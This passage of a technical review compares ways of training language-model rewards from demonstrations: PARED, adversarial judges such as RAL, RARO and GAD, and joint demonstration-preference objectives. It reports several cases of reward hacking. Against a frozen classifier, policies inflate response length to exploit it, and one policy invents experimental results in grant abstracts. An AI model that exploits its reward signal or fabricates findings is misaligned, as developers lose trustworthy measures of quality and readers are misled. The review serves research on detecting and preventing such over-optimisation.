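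Now suppose readers like 532 tokens best and their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from that length. If one unit is the dissatisfaction caused by an average length 132 tokens off target, the improvement over the starting policy is $d(3.21 - 2.58\,d)$. This has the form of Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula, and it peaks exactly at the demonstrator's average length. At $\beta = 0.5$ the policy overshoots the target by as much as it originally fell short, so it is no better than the starting policy.

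Refitting the classifier corrects this, because the line slopes downwards once the policy's average length passes 532 tokens.

### PARED before its length failure

Wiliński and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of frozen and refitted rewards, using a method called PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations). Its reward is $\log D$ from the eight-feature logistic classifier described earlier. GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets twice, once under instructions for adults and once under stricter instructions for children, producing 4,000 demonstrations. A single policy based on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model served both audiences, with a separate classifier for each.

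These classifiers had improved best-of-16 results only slightly despite their high AUCs, and a control experiment suggests one reason. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the audience instructions and one without, the overall AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.68. Much of the original separation therefore came from differences between GPT-5.1 and the model that wrote the negatives, and detecting those differences does not help in best-of-16.

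Reinforcement learning gave larger gains. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained policy's answers with the original model's on 400 held-out prompts per audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties, which the win rate excludes. "Instruct" below means the original chat model, and "direct reward" means reinforcement learning on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no classifier. The last column repeats the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma policy.

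| Method | Starting model | Qwen, adults | Qwen, children | Qwen, both | Gemma, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Instruct | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO | Instruct | 46.6% | 47.3% | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward | Instruct | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED, refitted | Instruct | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| DPO | SFT | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward | SFT | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
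| PARED, refitted | SFT | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% | 61.8% |

On Qwen, PARED after SFT did best, but its lead over DPO after SFT is small. Their 95% intervals overlap (83.0–88.2% for PARED, 78.9–84.7% for DPO), and the judge never compared the two directly. DPO also had less to learn from, because it trained for 250 steps on 4,000 fixed pairs while PARED sampled about 80,000 new responses.

Without SFT, PARED only tied with the direct reward, so the demonstrations added nothing measurable to the two quality scores. Those scores come from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that was presumably trained partly on human preferences, so PARED needs no new comparisons for its task but still relies on earlier ones. The best evidence that the classifier learned something useful from the demonstrations comes from the runs after SFT, where the direct reward made the Qwen policy worse than SFT alone for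 both audiences and the learned combination made it better.

It is unclear what the policy learned. After SFT, the classifier could barely distinguish the policy's responses from the demonstrations (AUC 0.52), so there was little gap left to close. The distance between the two in feature space then grew during training, from 0.0075 to 0.0236 on Wiliński and colleagues' measure, yet the win rate rose. Responses also became about 100 tokens longer, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may reflect the judge's preference for length or style.

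With 500 demonstrations, SFT reached 57.9%, PARED from the Instruct model 64.6%, and PARED after SFT 65.5%. PARED from the Instruct model plausibly beat SFT because reinforcement learning still made 1,250 updates and could sample new responses throughout, while SFT had an eighth as much text to copy as before. The result again depended on the audience. For adults, PARED scored 68.2% from the Instruct model and 57.8% after SFT, while for children it scored 60.8% from the Instruct model and 72.8% after SFT.

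### The length failure

All the PARED results above come from a refitted classifier. After a five-step warm-up, Wiliński and colleagues retrained it before scoring each batch of responses, giving half the weight to the original data and half to responses from the last 30 steps and their matching demonstrations. They then repeated the policy training with the classifier frozen after its first fit.

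After SFT, the frozen reward failed badly. The average response grew from 574 tokens in the first 50 steps to 1,480 in the last 50, while the demonstrations averaged 532. When the reward was refitted during training, the average response grew only from 553 tokens to 648.

The classifier uses named features, so its coefficients show why responses grew longer. Length and its square both had positive weights for both audiences. As a response grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens, they together raise the logit by 2.4 for adults and 2.1 for children, which multiplies the odds of being a demonstration by about 11 and 8. Interactions with other features alter these totals somewhat. After SFT, the classifier had almost no differences left to learn from, so its weights were probably poorly determined, but reinforcement learning amplifies such weights as readily as reliable ones.

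The KL penalty did little to hold the policy back. Its weight was 0.01. A response at $D = 0.5$ has a reward of $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, and the maximum is 0, so the policy can gain at most 0.69. By the formula for the objective, that would pay for a divergence of 69 nats, when best-of-N at N = 60,000 reaches only 10. (GRPO also rescales rewards within each group of responses, so the effective weight differs.)

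The frozen classifier's AUC on held-out demonstrations fell to 0.076, meaning it usually scored the policy's outputs as more expert-like than the demonstrations. With refitting, the AUC stayed near 0.54. Checking the AUC requires no preference labels and can detect this failure even while the policy's reward rises steadily. A developer could also stop training once the policy's average reward reaches that of the demonstrations.

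Win rates against the original Qwen model show the effect on quality:

| Features | Starting model | Frozen classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, with length | Instruct | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Eight, with length | SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | Instruct | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

SFT alone had reached 79.0%, so training against the frozen reward lowered that figure by about 21 points. The policy trained against the refitted reward beat the one trained against the frozen reward in 84.2% of direct comparisons. When training started from the Instruct model, the frozen classifier caused no comparable growth in length and still ranked demonstrations above the policy's outputs. The direct comparison was inconclusive (53.4%, with an interval of 48.9–57.8%). These results fit the account above, in which the problem starts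 once the policy has closed the gap that the classifier learned to detect.

Without the length feature, the two schedules perform almost equally. Wiliński and colleagues recommend refitting, but on these figures deleting one feature worked about as well after SFT. Starting from the Instruct model, deletion seems to have worked better, with 83.2% for a frozen seven-feature classifier against 72.1% for a refitted eight-feature one. However, Wiliński and colleagues caution against comparing feature sets, because the judge scored them in separate batches. Deletion is also possible only if the developer has named the features and found the faulty one, which nobody can do with a neural network that reads raw text.

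The same failure occurs outside PARED. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a smaller model against a discriminator that distinguishes its outputs from a teacher's. When the discriminator was frozen, the smaller model began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator was retrained throughout, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Bou and colleagues' policy also collapsed when its judge was frozen.

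A fixed reward can also be wrong before training begins. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranks a starting model's own responses by a score from a fixed teacher model. In one setting, responses with higher scores were more often correct. In another, even the highest-scoring tenth were almost never correct, and they were longer, more repetitive and more often cut off at the length limit. The same test suits a reward from a discriminator. A developer can rank samples from the starting policy by the reward and read the top tenth before starting reinforcement learning.

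### How far PARED's results carry

The method transferred only partly to other settings. On Gemma, SFT brought no gain, and PARED after SFT reached 61.8%, improving on SFT mainly in answers to children. The direct reward did much better on Gemma, at 75.9%. When training started from the Instruct model, Gemma's distance from the demonstrations in feature space fell by only 10%, compared with 69% for Qwen. On a second set of prompts, from UltraFeedback with demonstrations by the open model DeepSeek-V3.2, the Qwen policy reached 71.7% when trained from the Instruct model and 66.6% when trained after SFT, compared with 56.1% for SFT alone.

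One language model judged every comparison. Wiliński and colleagues reduced the risk of circular results by using different model families for the demonstrations, the quality scores and the judging, though these models could still share a bias toward certain styles. The reported intervals account for the sampling of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

Gao, Aouad and Ackermann's teams studied preference rewards, while Wiliński and colleagues did not train a Bradley–Terry reward model or plot quality against KL. None of these studies compares over-optimisation curves for preference and demonstration rewards on the same task, so it is unknown which peaks earlier or higher. Gao and colleagues' set-up could be used to find out. The gold model would label comparisons for the preference reward, a stronger policy would write demonstrations for the demonstration reward, and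 the same optimiser would train against each while the gold model measured quality.

### Would the remedies for preference models work?

A developer can train an ensemble of reward models and use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This works when the models err in different ways, because the others are then unlikely to overrate a response that one overrates. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, though according to its title, one of the cited studies found that they don't eliminate it. Discriminators trained on the same demonstrations and negatives would probably gain less, because the shortcut is a real difference between the two sets, so every member can learn it. If three members score a short answer 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and a needlessly long one 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, the long one still has the higher minimum. Training each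 member on negatives from a different model might produce more useful disagreement.

A developer can set the KL budget from the discriminator's logits. For an ideal discriminator, the average logit over the demonstrations equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the divergence at which the policy would match the demonstrator. In the length example this is 0.39 nats, which is where the quality curve peaks. A real classifier gives only an estimate, which the developer should compute on held-out demonstrations because it will be too high if the classifier has memorised its training data.

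A budget also doesn't control which behaviours the policy changes. In the earlier example, the opening line that restates the question accounts for 95% of the divergence between the demonstrator and the model, and correctness accounts for the other 5%. A policy that stays within budget would still mostly learn to write the opening line.

**Off-policy correction.** Ackermann and colleagues retrain the preference model on its original comparisons, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy $\pi_i$ would be likely to write. If $\pi_1$ is the SFT policy that wrote the pair, the weight is

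$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w)\,\pi_i(y_l)}{\pi_1(y_w)\,\pi_1(y_l)}.$$

If the policy moves from writing A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to writing them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a comparison of A with B counts three times as much as before, and a comparison of B with C counts a fifth as much. This reweighting needs no new labels. Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples and moved the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy, because the corrected reward model is most accurate there.

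On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, two corrections to proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as scored by a gold reward model. The corrected version also beat DPO. Tuning a KL penalty improved ordinary PPO, but its win rate stayed below that of the corrected version.

The weighting itself may account for little of the gain. Weights for whole texts vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of $e^{100}$ into about 1.1. In a single-run ablation, the ordinary method reached 59.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, adding one corrected reward model raised it to 68.6%, and a second correction raised it to 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further from its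 starting point in stages.

The same weights would work for a discriminator, because reweighting the old negatives imitates a sample from the current policy. But there is little reason to do this when the developer can sample the current policy directly. New negatives take only computing time, whereas a preference model needs people to judge the new responses, which Ackermann and colleagues' weights avoid. Gao and colleagues' formula estimates the benefit of fresh judgements. If a developer replaces the reward model $k$ times over the same total distance, it predicts an extra gain of $b\,d\log k$, provided that $a$ and $b$ stay constant. Refitting a discriminator should not be expected to follow this formula, because new negatives update the contrast with the policy but don't show which of its responses are better.

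## Does reinforcement learning work when the reward model is retrained alongside the policy?

It works on most of the tasks researchers have tried. Policies trained this way have usually beaten policies trained with SFT on the same demonstrations. On problems with short, checkable answers, some have matched policies trained with a verifier, a program that tests whether an answer is correct. Training needs several techniques to keep it stable, and the resulting reward model is hard to reuse because it is fitted to one policy.

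### The loop

Bou and colleagues use the simplest version, which they call Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). Their dataset contains prompts and reference answers but no worked reasoning. At each step, the policy takes 64 or 128 prompts and writes 8 or 16 responses to each, with reasoning followed by a final answer. A separate language model, the judge, reads the prompt and the final answer but never the reasoning. It outputs one token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one, and the probability it gives to A is the reward. GRPO updates the policy on these rewards, and then the judge is trained to label the references A and the policy's new answers B.

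Responses in the wrong format get zero reward and are left out of the judge's training data, because stray reasoning in an answer would reveal who wrote it. Wiliński and colleagues retrained their classifier before scoring each batch, while generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the method in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, scores each batch before retraining.

When the policy writes like the demonstrator, a judge that sees one answer at a time struggles to tell them apart. Its verdicts become nearly random, and the policy's reward becomes noisy. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, therefore introduce RARO, in which a "relativistic critic" sees the expert's answer and the policy's answer together. The critic reasons in writing, then names the better answer or declares a tie. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic prefers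 its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The critic receives 1 for naming the expert's answer and, on mathematical tasks, 0.55 for a tie, so it maximizes its expected reward by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 55% confident in either answer. On poetry, the critic's tie reward is 0.5, so a tie never has a higher expected reward than a guess. The same language model serves as both policy and critic, and each GRPO update trains it in both roles.

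### Keeping the loop stable

If the judge learns much faster than the policy, it gives every generated answer a score near zero. GRPO worsens this by dividing by the spread of scores within each group. Scores between 0.001 and 0.01 then produce the same update as scores between 0.1 and 1, so small differences that may be mostly noise change the policy as much as large ones would. Bou and colleagues slow the judge down with an update gate, which skips its training whenever a running average of its accuracy on new batches exceeds a threshold (75% on most tasks, 90% on multiplication). The gate never skips more than 50 updates in a row (20 on multiplication), so the judge still trains regularly on the current policy's answers. Damani and colleagues say their engineering reduced the instability of this kind of training but did not eliminate it.

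A judge trained only on the newest outputs can lose the ability to recognise older ones, and the policy can then cycle through the same few tricks. Cai and colleagues used a replay buffer that drew half of the critic's comparisons from past outputs. When they removed it, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually scored everything as a tie. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT. Bou and colleagues needed a buffer only for their hardest task, where replayed outputs and their references made up a third of the judge's training examples.

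On that task, they also kept two copies of the judge. One copy, with weights $\phi$, trains on the classification data. The other, with weights $\bar\phi$, computes the rewards and follows the first slowly:

$$\bar\phi \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar\phi + \tau\,\phi.$$

With $\tau = 0.005$, the older weights still make up half of the reward copy after 138 updates. This smooths the reward, but a trick the policy has found continues to be rewarded for some time after the training copy learns to detect it.

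All three adversarial methods also penalise KL divergence from a reference policy, but only weakly. Bou and colleagues use weights between 0.005 and 0.05, and a weight in this range did little to restrain Wiliński and colleagues' policy. Most of the restraint must therefore come from retraining the judge.

GAD needs a one-epoch warm-up, in which the policy goes through SFT on the demonstrations while the discriminator trains on the policy's outputs. With this warm-up, GPT-4o graded GAD's 7-billion-parameter policy at 50.8, compared with 49.2 for SFT alone. The score fell to 49.0 without the discriminator's warm-up and to 49.7 without the policy's. On a 3-billion-parameter model, training the discriminator with the Bradley–Terry loss instead of an ordinary classification loss raised the score by 1.0 point. Both losses lead to the same ranking in theory, so the difference presumably comes from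 how smoothly each one trains.

### Tasks with a checkable answer

Three of Bou and colleagues' tasks have a verifier, which they used only to evaluate RAL. They used a 0.6-billion-parameter policy for multiplying two four-digit integers, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for Countdown-Code, and an 8-billion-parameter policy for SMILES-to-formula, in which the model works out a molecule's chemical formula from its structure written as a line of text (a SMILES string).

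| Training signal | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES-to-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the reference answers | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifier multiplied by judge | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, largest judge | 0.949 (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.816 (32B) |

On multiplication and Countdown-Code, RAL's lead over the verifier is within the 95% intervals, which are about ±0.02. RAL also trained for longer, and each score is the model's best across all evaluations, which slightly favours longer runs. Countdown-Code gives 0.2 for a well-formed program that fails, so SFT's 0.449 would correspond to about 31% correct if all its answers were well formed.

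It is less surprising than it looks that a judge can stand in for a verifier. The reference answer to a multiplication problem is always the correct product. If the policy gives that product with probability $p$, the ideal judge scores it

$$D^* = \frac{1}{1+p}$$

and scores every wrong answer 0. The reward for a correct answer falls from nearly 1 to 0.5 as the policy improves, but it always stays above the reward for a wrong one. An ideal judge is therefore a verifier on this task, and the fading signal does no harm. The experiment matches this account. The judge's accuracy fell towards 50% during training, while its scores continued to track how far each answer was from the correct one.

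Real judges are less exact, which may help. They gave higher scores to wrong answers that were closer to the right one, and the larger judges did so more consistently. A verifier gives every wrong answer the same reward. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight of its attempts fail in about two-thirds of cases, and the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO because their rewards are equal. Bou and colleagues found that RAL produced usable differences in reward for many more prompts, which they suggest is one reason it beat the verifier on SMILES-to-formula.

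The row for the verifier multiplied by the judge complicates this explanation. The product is zero for every wrong answer, so it gives no partial credit. Correct formulas written in the same way get the same judge score, since the judge sees only the prompt and the answer. After GRPO's rescaling, the product should therefore train the policy almost exactly as the verifier does, yet the policy trained on it scored 0.10 higher. Some of the variation between runs probably has nothing to do with the reward, which makes RAL's lead of 0.14 less impressive.

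The judge also had more information than "reference answers alone" implies. Its prompt lists the rules a valid solution must satisfy on Countdown-Code and describes the reference as the exact product on multiplication, so the judge didn't have to infer those criteria from examples. On SMILES-to-formula, the prompt contains only the question and the candidate answer.

SFT scored 0.945 on SMILES-to-formula, higher than every other method, while the best RAL policy scored 0.816. SFT trained the policy to answer directly, without reasoning, which fails for four-digit multiplication but is evidently adequate for counting atoms. Where the answers can be imitated directly, learning a reward first takes more work and performs worse, so a developer should try SFT first.

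Cai and colleagues came close to verifier training but did not match it. On their version of Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy reached 54.4%, compared with 57.7% for verifier training and 40.7% for SFT. On DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems, the gap was wider at every size:

| Policy size | SFT | RARO | Verifier |
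|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| 3 billion | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO also needs more training steps than training with a verifier, because the critic has to learn to tell answers apart before its reward is useful. Each step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath.

The best evidence that RARO's critic learned something about quality comes from a knockout tournament. The trained policy wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, and the critic chose between them in pairs by majority vote over four readings. This raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 10.6 points, from 57.8% to 68.4%. Recognising the expert's style could not have helped, because the same policy wrote both answers in each pair. Using an answer key to choose among 16 answers from the verifier-trained policy added 10.7 points at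 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters, the answer key added 20.0 points to the verifier-trained policy, while the critic added 10.4 to RARO's policy.

### Open-ended writing

When a writing task has no single right answer, the reward model has to learn from examples what good writing looks like, and researchers need another way to measure success.

Bou and colleagues first tested whether the reward could convey a topic. They repeatedly gave an 8-billion-parameter policy the same prompt, which asked for a plausible research abstract. All 5,000 reference abstracts came from medicine and biology. They retrained a 14-billion-parameter judge throughout, and nearly all the policy's abstracts became biomedical. The variety of the abstracts fell at first and then recovered.

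They compared this with a frozen judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku chose which of two abstracts, one real and one generated, was real, and its prompt stated that the real ones were medical or biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts described the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic in environmental toxicology. A judge that reads one or two abstracts at a time cannot detect that they are all about oysters. Retraining the reward model makes the repetition detectable, because a theme that is common in the negative samples and rare among the references gets a score close to zero.

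However, the two judges differed in more than whether they were retrained. Haiku never trained on the reference abstracts, and it gave a reward of 0 or 1, while the other judge gave a probability. The collapse shows what can happen with an off-the-shelf judge, but it doesn't isolate the effect of freezing a judge that had learned from the references.

The hardest task was to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from its title. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion, and training used about 20,000 real abstracts from 2026. Evaluators saw a title with one real and one generated abstract, and tried to pick the generated one. The fooling rate is the share of comparisons in which they chose wrongly, so 50% means they did no better than chance. The human evaluators all held or were studying for a doctorate in a biomedical field.

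| Author of the generated abstract | Fooling rate, five language-model judges | Fooling rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |
| Policy before RAL | at most 4% | 44% |
| Policy after RAL | 35% | 55% |

Training raised the rate at which the policy fooled language-model judges from almost nothing to 35%. The result for people is less clear. The policy fooled them 44% of the time before training and 55% after, with a 95% interval of ±9 points around the final figure. If the earlier figure is equally uncertain, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

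A fooling rate measures how similar a text seems to the references when judged by a particular reader. Any trait that reveals who wrote the text lowers the rate, even one that readers might like. An untrained open model fooled more people than three newer commercial models, but that probably doesn't mean it wrote better proposals.

Rewarding the policy for resembling real abstracts can also teach it bad behaviour. Real abstracts describe preliminary results, so the policy learned to describe them too, although it had only a title and no results. One generated abstract about kidney injury includes an invented result, that the applicants' treatment outperformed a leading drug candidate in mice. The evaluators saw only the text, so they could not check this claim. Bou and colleagues plan to give the policy and the judge real findings, which would at least let the judge penalise invented ones.

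Cai and colleagues tested quality directly on poetry. Their demonstrations were roughly 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 chose the better of each generated poem and its human original. The 7-billion-parameter policy won 25.0% of comparisons, against 5.9% for SFT and 1.2% for the starting model. One language model's judgment is limited evidence, but a poem could win even if it was obviously not by the same poet as the original. The critic was much less useful here than in mathematics. When it chose the best of several poems by tournament, the 7-billion-parameter policy's win rate stayed at 25.0%, although GPT-5's average score for the poems rose from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. The critic's and the policy's rewards also oscillated during training on poetry, but not on the mathematical tasks.

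GAD's demonstrations were GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 user prompts. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GAD scored 52.1 when graded by GPT-4o, compared with 50.6 for SFT and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. In almost all comparisons, human annotators preferred the GAD policy to the SFT one more than half the time. SFT reproduced more of GPT-5-Chat's exact phrases yet scored lower, which suggests that the discriminator rewarded something broader than wording.

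Answers can grow too long even when the discriminator is retrained. The 14-billion-parameter policy's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, and 322 for the model before training. An ideal discriminator would have given lower scores to answers a third longer than the teacher's. The team also chose each final checkpoint by its GPT-4o score from among those with answers of acceptable length, so controlling length still depended partly on human selection.

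### Matching features without a discriminator

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, remove the judge altogether. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, passes the demonstration and the policy's outputs through a frozen copy of the starting model and records its internal activations at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its depth. Each text $y$ thus becomes a long list of numbers, $\phi(y)$. If $y$ is the demonstration, the reward for an output $\hat y$ is

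$$r(\hat y) = 2\,\phi(\hat y)^\top\Big(\phi(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi}\big[\phi(\tilde y)\big]\Big).$$

An output's reward is higher the more it resembles the demonstration and lower the more it resembles the policy's other outputs. Suppose there are two kinds of text, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the demonstration is of the first kind. If the policy produces both kinds equally often, the first kind gets a reward of +1 and the second gets −1. Once the policy produces only the first kind, both rewards are zero.

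This reward is very nearly a discriminator. If a logistic classifier's weights start at zero, the first gradient step moves them in the direction of the difference in brackets, so the classifier's score for $\hat y$ after that step is proportional to the reward above. Jelassi and colleagues recompute the difference from new outputs at every update, which keeps the reward current. They have no separate reward model that could learn faster than the policy or lose the ability to detect its earlier exploits.

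On coding benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this method solved 54.8% of problems, compared with 48.3% after SFT and 53.5% after verifier training. When the training data was raw code with no tests to run, the method still beat SFT, 54.8% to 50.4%. On translation, it scored slightly higher than SFT on an automatic quality metric (0.725 versus 0.717). Jelassi and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on outputs only eight tokens long. They didn't compare their method with a trained discriminator, so it is unclear how much the simplification hurts performance.

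Replacing the frozen network's learned weights with random ones hurt the results only modestly. Rescaling the features so that a few of them didn't dominate mattered more than the learned weights. The reward probably measures general similarity to the demonstration more than quality. It also requires a demonstration for the same prompt, so it can't score an answer to a new question.

### Does a larger judge help?

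A larger judge helped in Bou and colleagues' experiments, which kept the policy and training settings fixed and varied only the judge. On Countdown-Code, policies trained with the smaller judges stopped improving or got worse, while a 32-billion-parameter judge, about 19 times the size of the policy, produced the best result. On SMILES-to-formula, moving from an 8-billion- to a 32-billion-parameter judge gained only 0.04, slightly more than the margin of error on the difference.

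Cai and colleagues gave their critic more capacity by letting it reason before giving a verdict. When they removed the reasoning, the critic output a tie every time, and the policy's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%.

GAD's results suggest the opposite. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered a 3-billion-parameter policy's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Similarly enlarging the discriminator for a 7-billion-parameter policy lowered that policy's score from 50.8 to 50.5. The team concludes that the policy and discriminator should be evenly matched. Jelassi and colleagues also found no gain from a larger feature network.

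These findings may be compatible. In arithmetic, a larger judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and there is little style for it to detect. In chat, a larger judge can also detect the teacher's style more easily, but the developer doesn't want it to detect authorship. Bou and colleagues' update gate may also matter, since it prevents a large judge from getting too far ahead of the policy. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the judge's size on open-ended writing with and without a gate. For the NIH abstracts, Bou and colleagues used the largest judge available to them and reported no results with a smaller one.

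### A reward for one policy

The judge has to be retrained as the policy changes because its ideal score for a response depends on how often the current policy writes that response. This also makes its reward hard to interpret during training. When the reward is $D$, its average can approach 0.5 either because the policy has matched the demonstrator or because the judge is too weak to tell the two apart. In the NIH experiment, the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell as the policy found responses that the judge misclassified, then recovered as the judge learned to classify them. Cai and colleagues observe that their critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and that they could not extract a stable set of criteria from its written explanations. A developer therefore needs an outside measure of quality to decide when to stop training, and in open-ended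 writing that usually means the human or model comparisons that the method was supposed to avoid.

None of these teams reports training a second policy against a finished judge. This might work for multiplication, because the ideal judge is a verifier regardless of which policy it trained with. It probably wouldn't work for open-ended tasks, because a judge retrained until its own policy matches the demonstrator gives every response the same score. A replay buffer would help the judge keep some of its ability to tell responses apart, but only for faults that the first policy had. After training, RARO's critic can still be used to choose among its own policy's answers.

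Developers can reuse the human comparisons behind a Bradley–Terry reward model for the next policy. If they train the judge alongside the policy, they can reuse the demonstrations and the procedure, but each new policy requires another training run. GAD's run for the 14-billion-parameter model took about 30 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

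## How can demonstrations and preference comparisons be combined in one objective?

A developer can combine demonstrations and preference comparisons by choosing the single reward that makes all the data most probable. When the two kinds of data disagree, the result is a compromise that depends on the weight of each. Other methods use the two in sequence, use demonstrations to set a target score, or multiply a reward learned from demonstrations by a second signal.

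### What each kind of data adds

Demonstrations can give the reward model examples of responses that the policy would never write, whereas comparisons usually rank the policy's own responses. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated robots whose true reward is known. For one running robot, the losing runs in the comparisons scored about 7,200 on average, the winning runs about 9,400 and the demonstrations about 11,600. A reward model fitted to the comparisons alone had to extrapolate to score runs better than nearly all its data. Policies trained against it started from a good imitation of the demonstrations and improved little. A reward model fitted to both kinds of data produced better policies on all three robots, even though training started from a random policy. The design favoured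 this result, because it guaranteed that the demonstrations were better than the runs in the comparisons.

A demonstration shows one acceptable response, but not how far a response can differ from it and still be acceptable. Preference comparisons add information about that limit. Li and colleagues argue that this matters most for safety, where a model needs a precise boundary between permitted and forbidden behaviour. Comparing two similar answers, one just inside the boundary and one just outside it, locates the boundary better than any number of demonstrated refusals.

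### The joint objective

Li and colleagues call their method Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). It assumes that one reward $r$ explains both datasets. The demonstrator writes as a KL-penalised optimiser of $r$ would, and the labeller picks winners by the Bradley–Terry rule. If the two datasets are independent, the probability of all the data is the product of two probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. Zeng and colleagues write the objective in their tutorial as

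$$\max_r\;\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\text{comparisons}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ is the optimal policy for $r$, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are weights that the developer chooses. Setting $\gamma=0$ leaves ordinary reward modelling from comparisons, and setting $\alpha=0$ leaves maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

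The two terms have the same gradients as in those separate methods, so AIHF needs only two alternating steps:

1. Train the policy against the current reward for a while, for example with proximal policy optimisation.
2. Draw a demonstration, an output from the newest policy and a labelled comparison, add the two gradients with their weights, and update the reward.

Running reinforcement learning to completion before every reward update would take too much computation, so Li and colleagues sample from the partly trained policy instead. They prove that, under their assumptions, the error from this shortcut and the gradient of the objective both shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows, so training settles, though possibly at a reward that is only locally best.

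In their tutorial, Zeng and colleagues replace the demonstration term with the Bradley–Terry loss from their demonstration-only method, applied to pairs of demonstrations and policy outputs, because the plain difference between the two scores can grow without limit. The joint version has an advantage once the policy matches the demonstrator, because the comparisons still separate good responses from bad ones when the demonstration pairs favour a flat reward.

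### A worked example

Suppose a reference policy writes the same three responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and let $\beta=1$. A demonstrator answers the prompt ten times, writing A six times, B three times and C once. Labellers then compare A with B ten times and prefer B seven times.

The demonstrations alone give rewards of $\log(0.6/0.2)=1.10$ for A, 0 for B and −1.61 for C, so A leads B by 1.10. The comparisons alone put B ahead of A by $\log(7/3)=0.85$ and give no information about C.

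For the joint fit, let $g$ be A's lead over B and $w$ the weight of one demonstration relative to one comparison. The best $g$ satisfies

$$6w+3 = 9w\,\sigma(g-0.41)+10\,\sigma(g).$$

The left side is the number of times A was observed, six as a demonstration and three as the winner of a comparison. The right side is the number the reward predicts, given nine demonstrations of A or B and ten comparisons. The 0.41 is $\log(0.3/0.2)$, because the reference policy writes B 1.5 times as often as A. With equal weights, the solution is $g=0.09$, which makes the right side 3.8 + 5.2 = 9.

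| Weight of a demonstration, $w$ | A's lead over B | Optimal policy for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (comparisons only) | −0.85 | undetermined |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | 0.31, 0.59, 0.10 |
| 1 | +0.09 | 0.38, 0.52, 0.10 |
| 2 | +0.41 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 |
| 4 | +0.67 | 0.51, 0.39, 0.10 |
| Demonstrations only | +1.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

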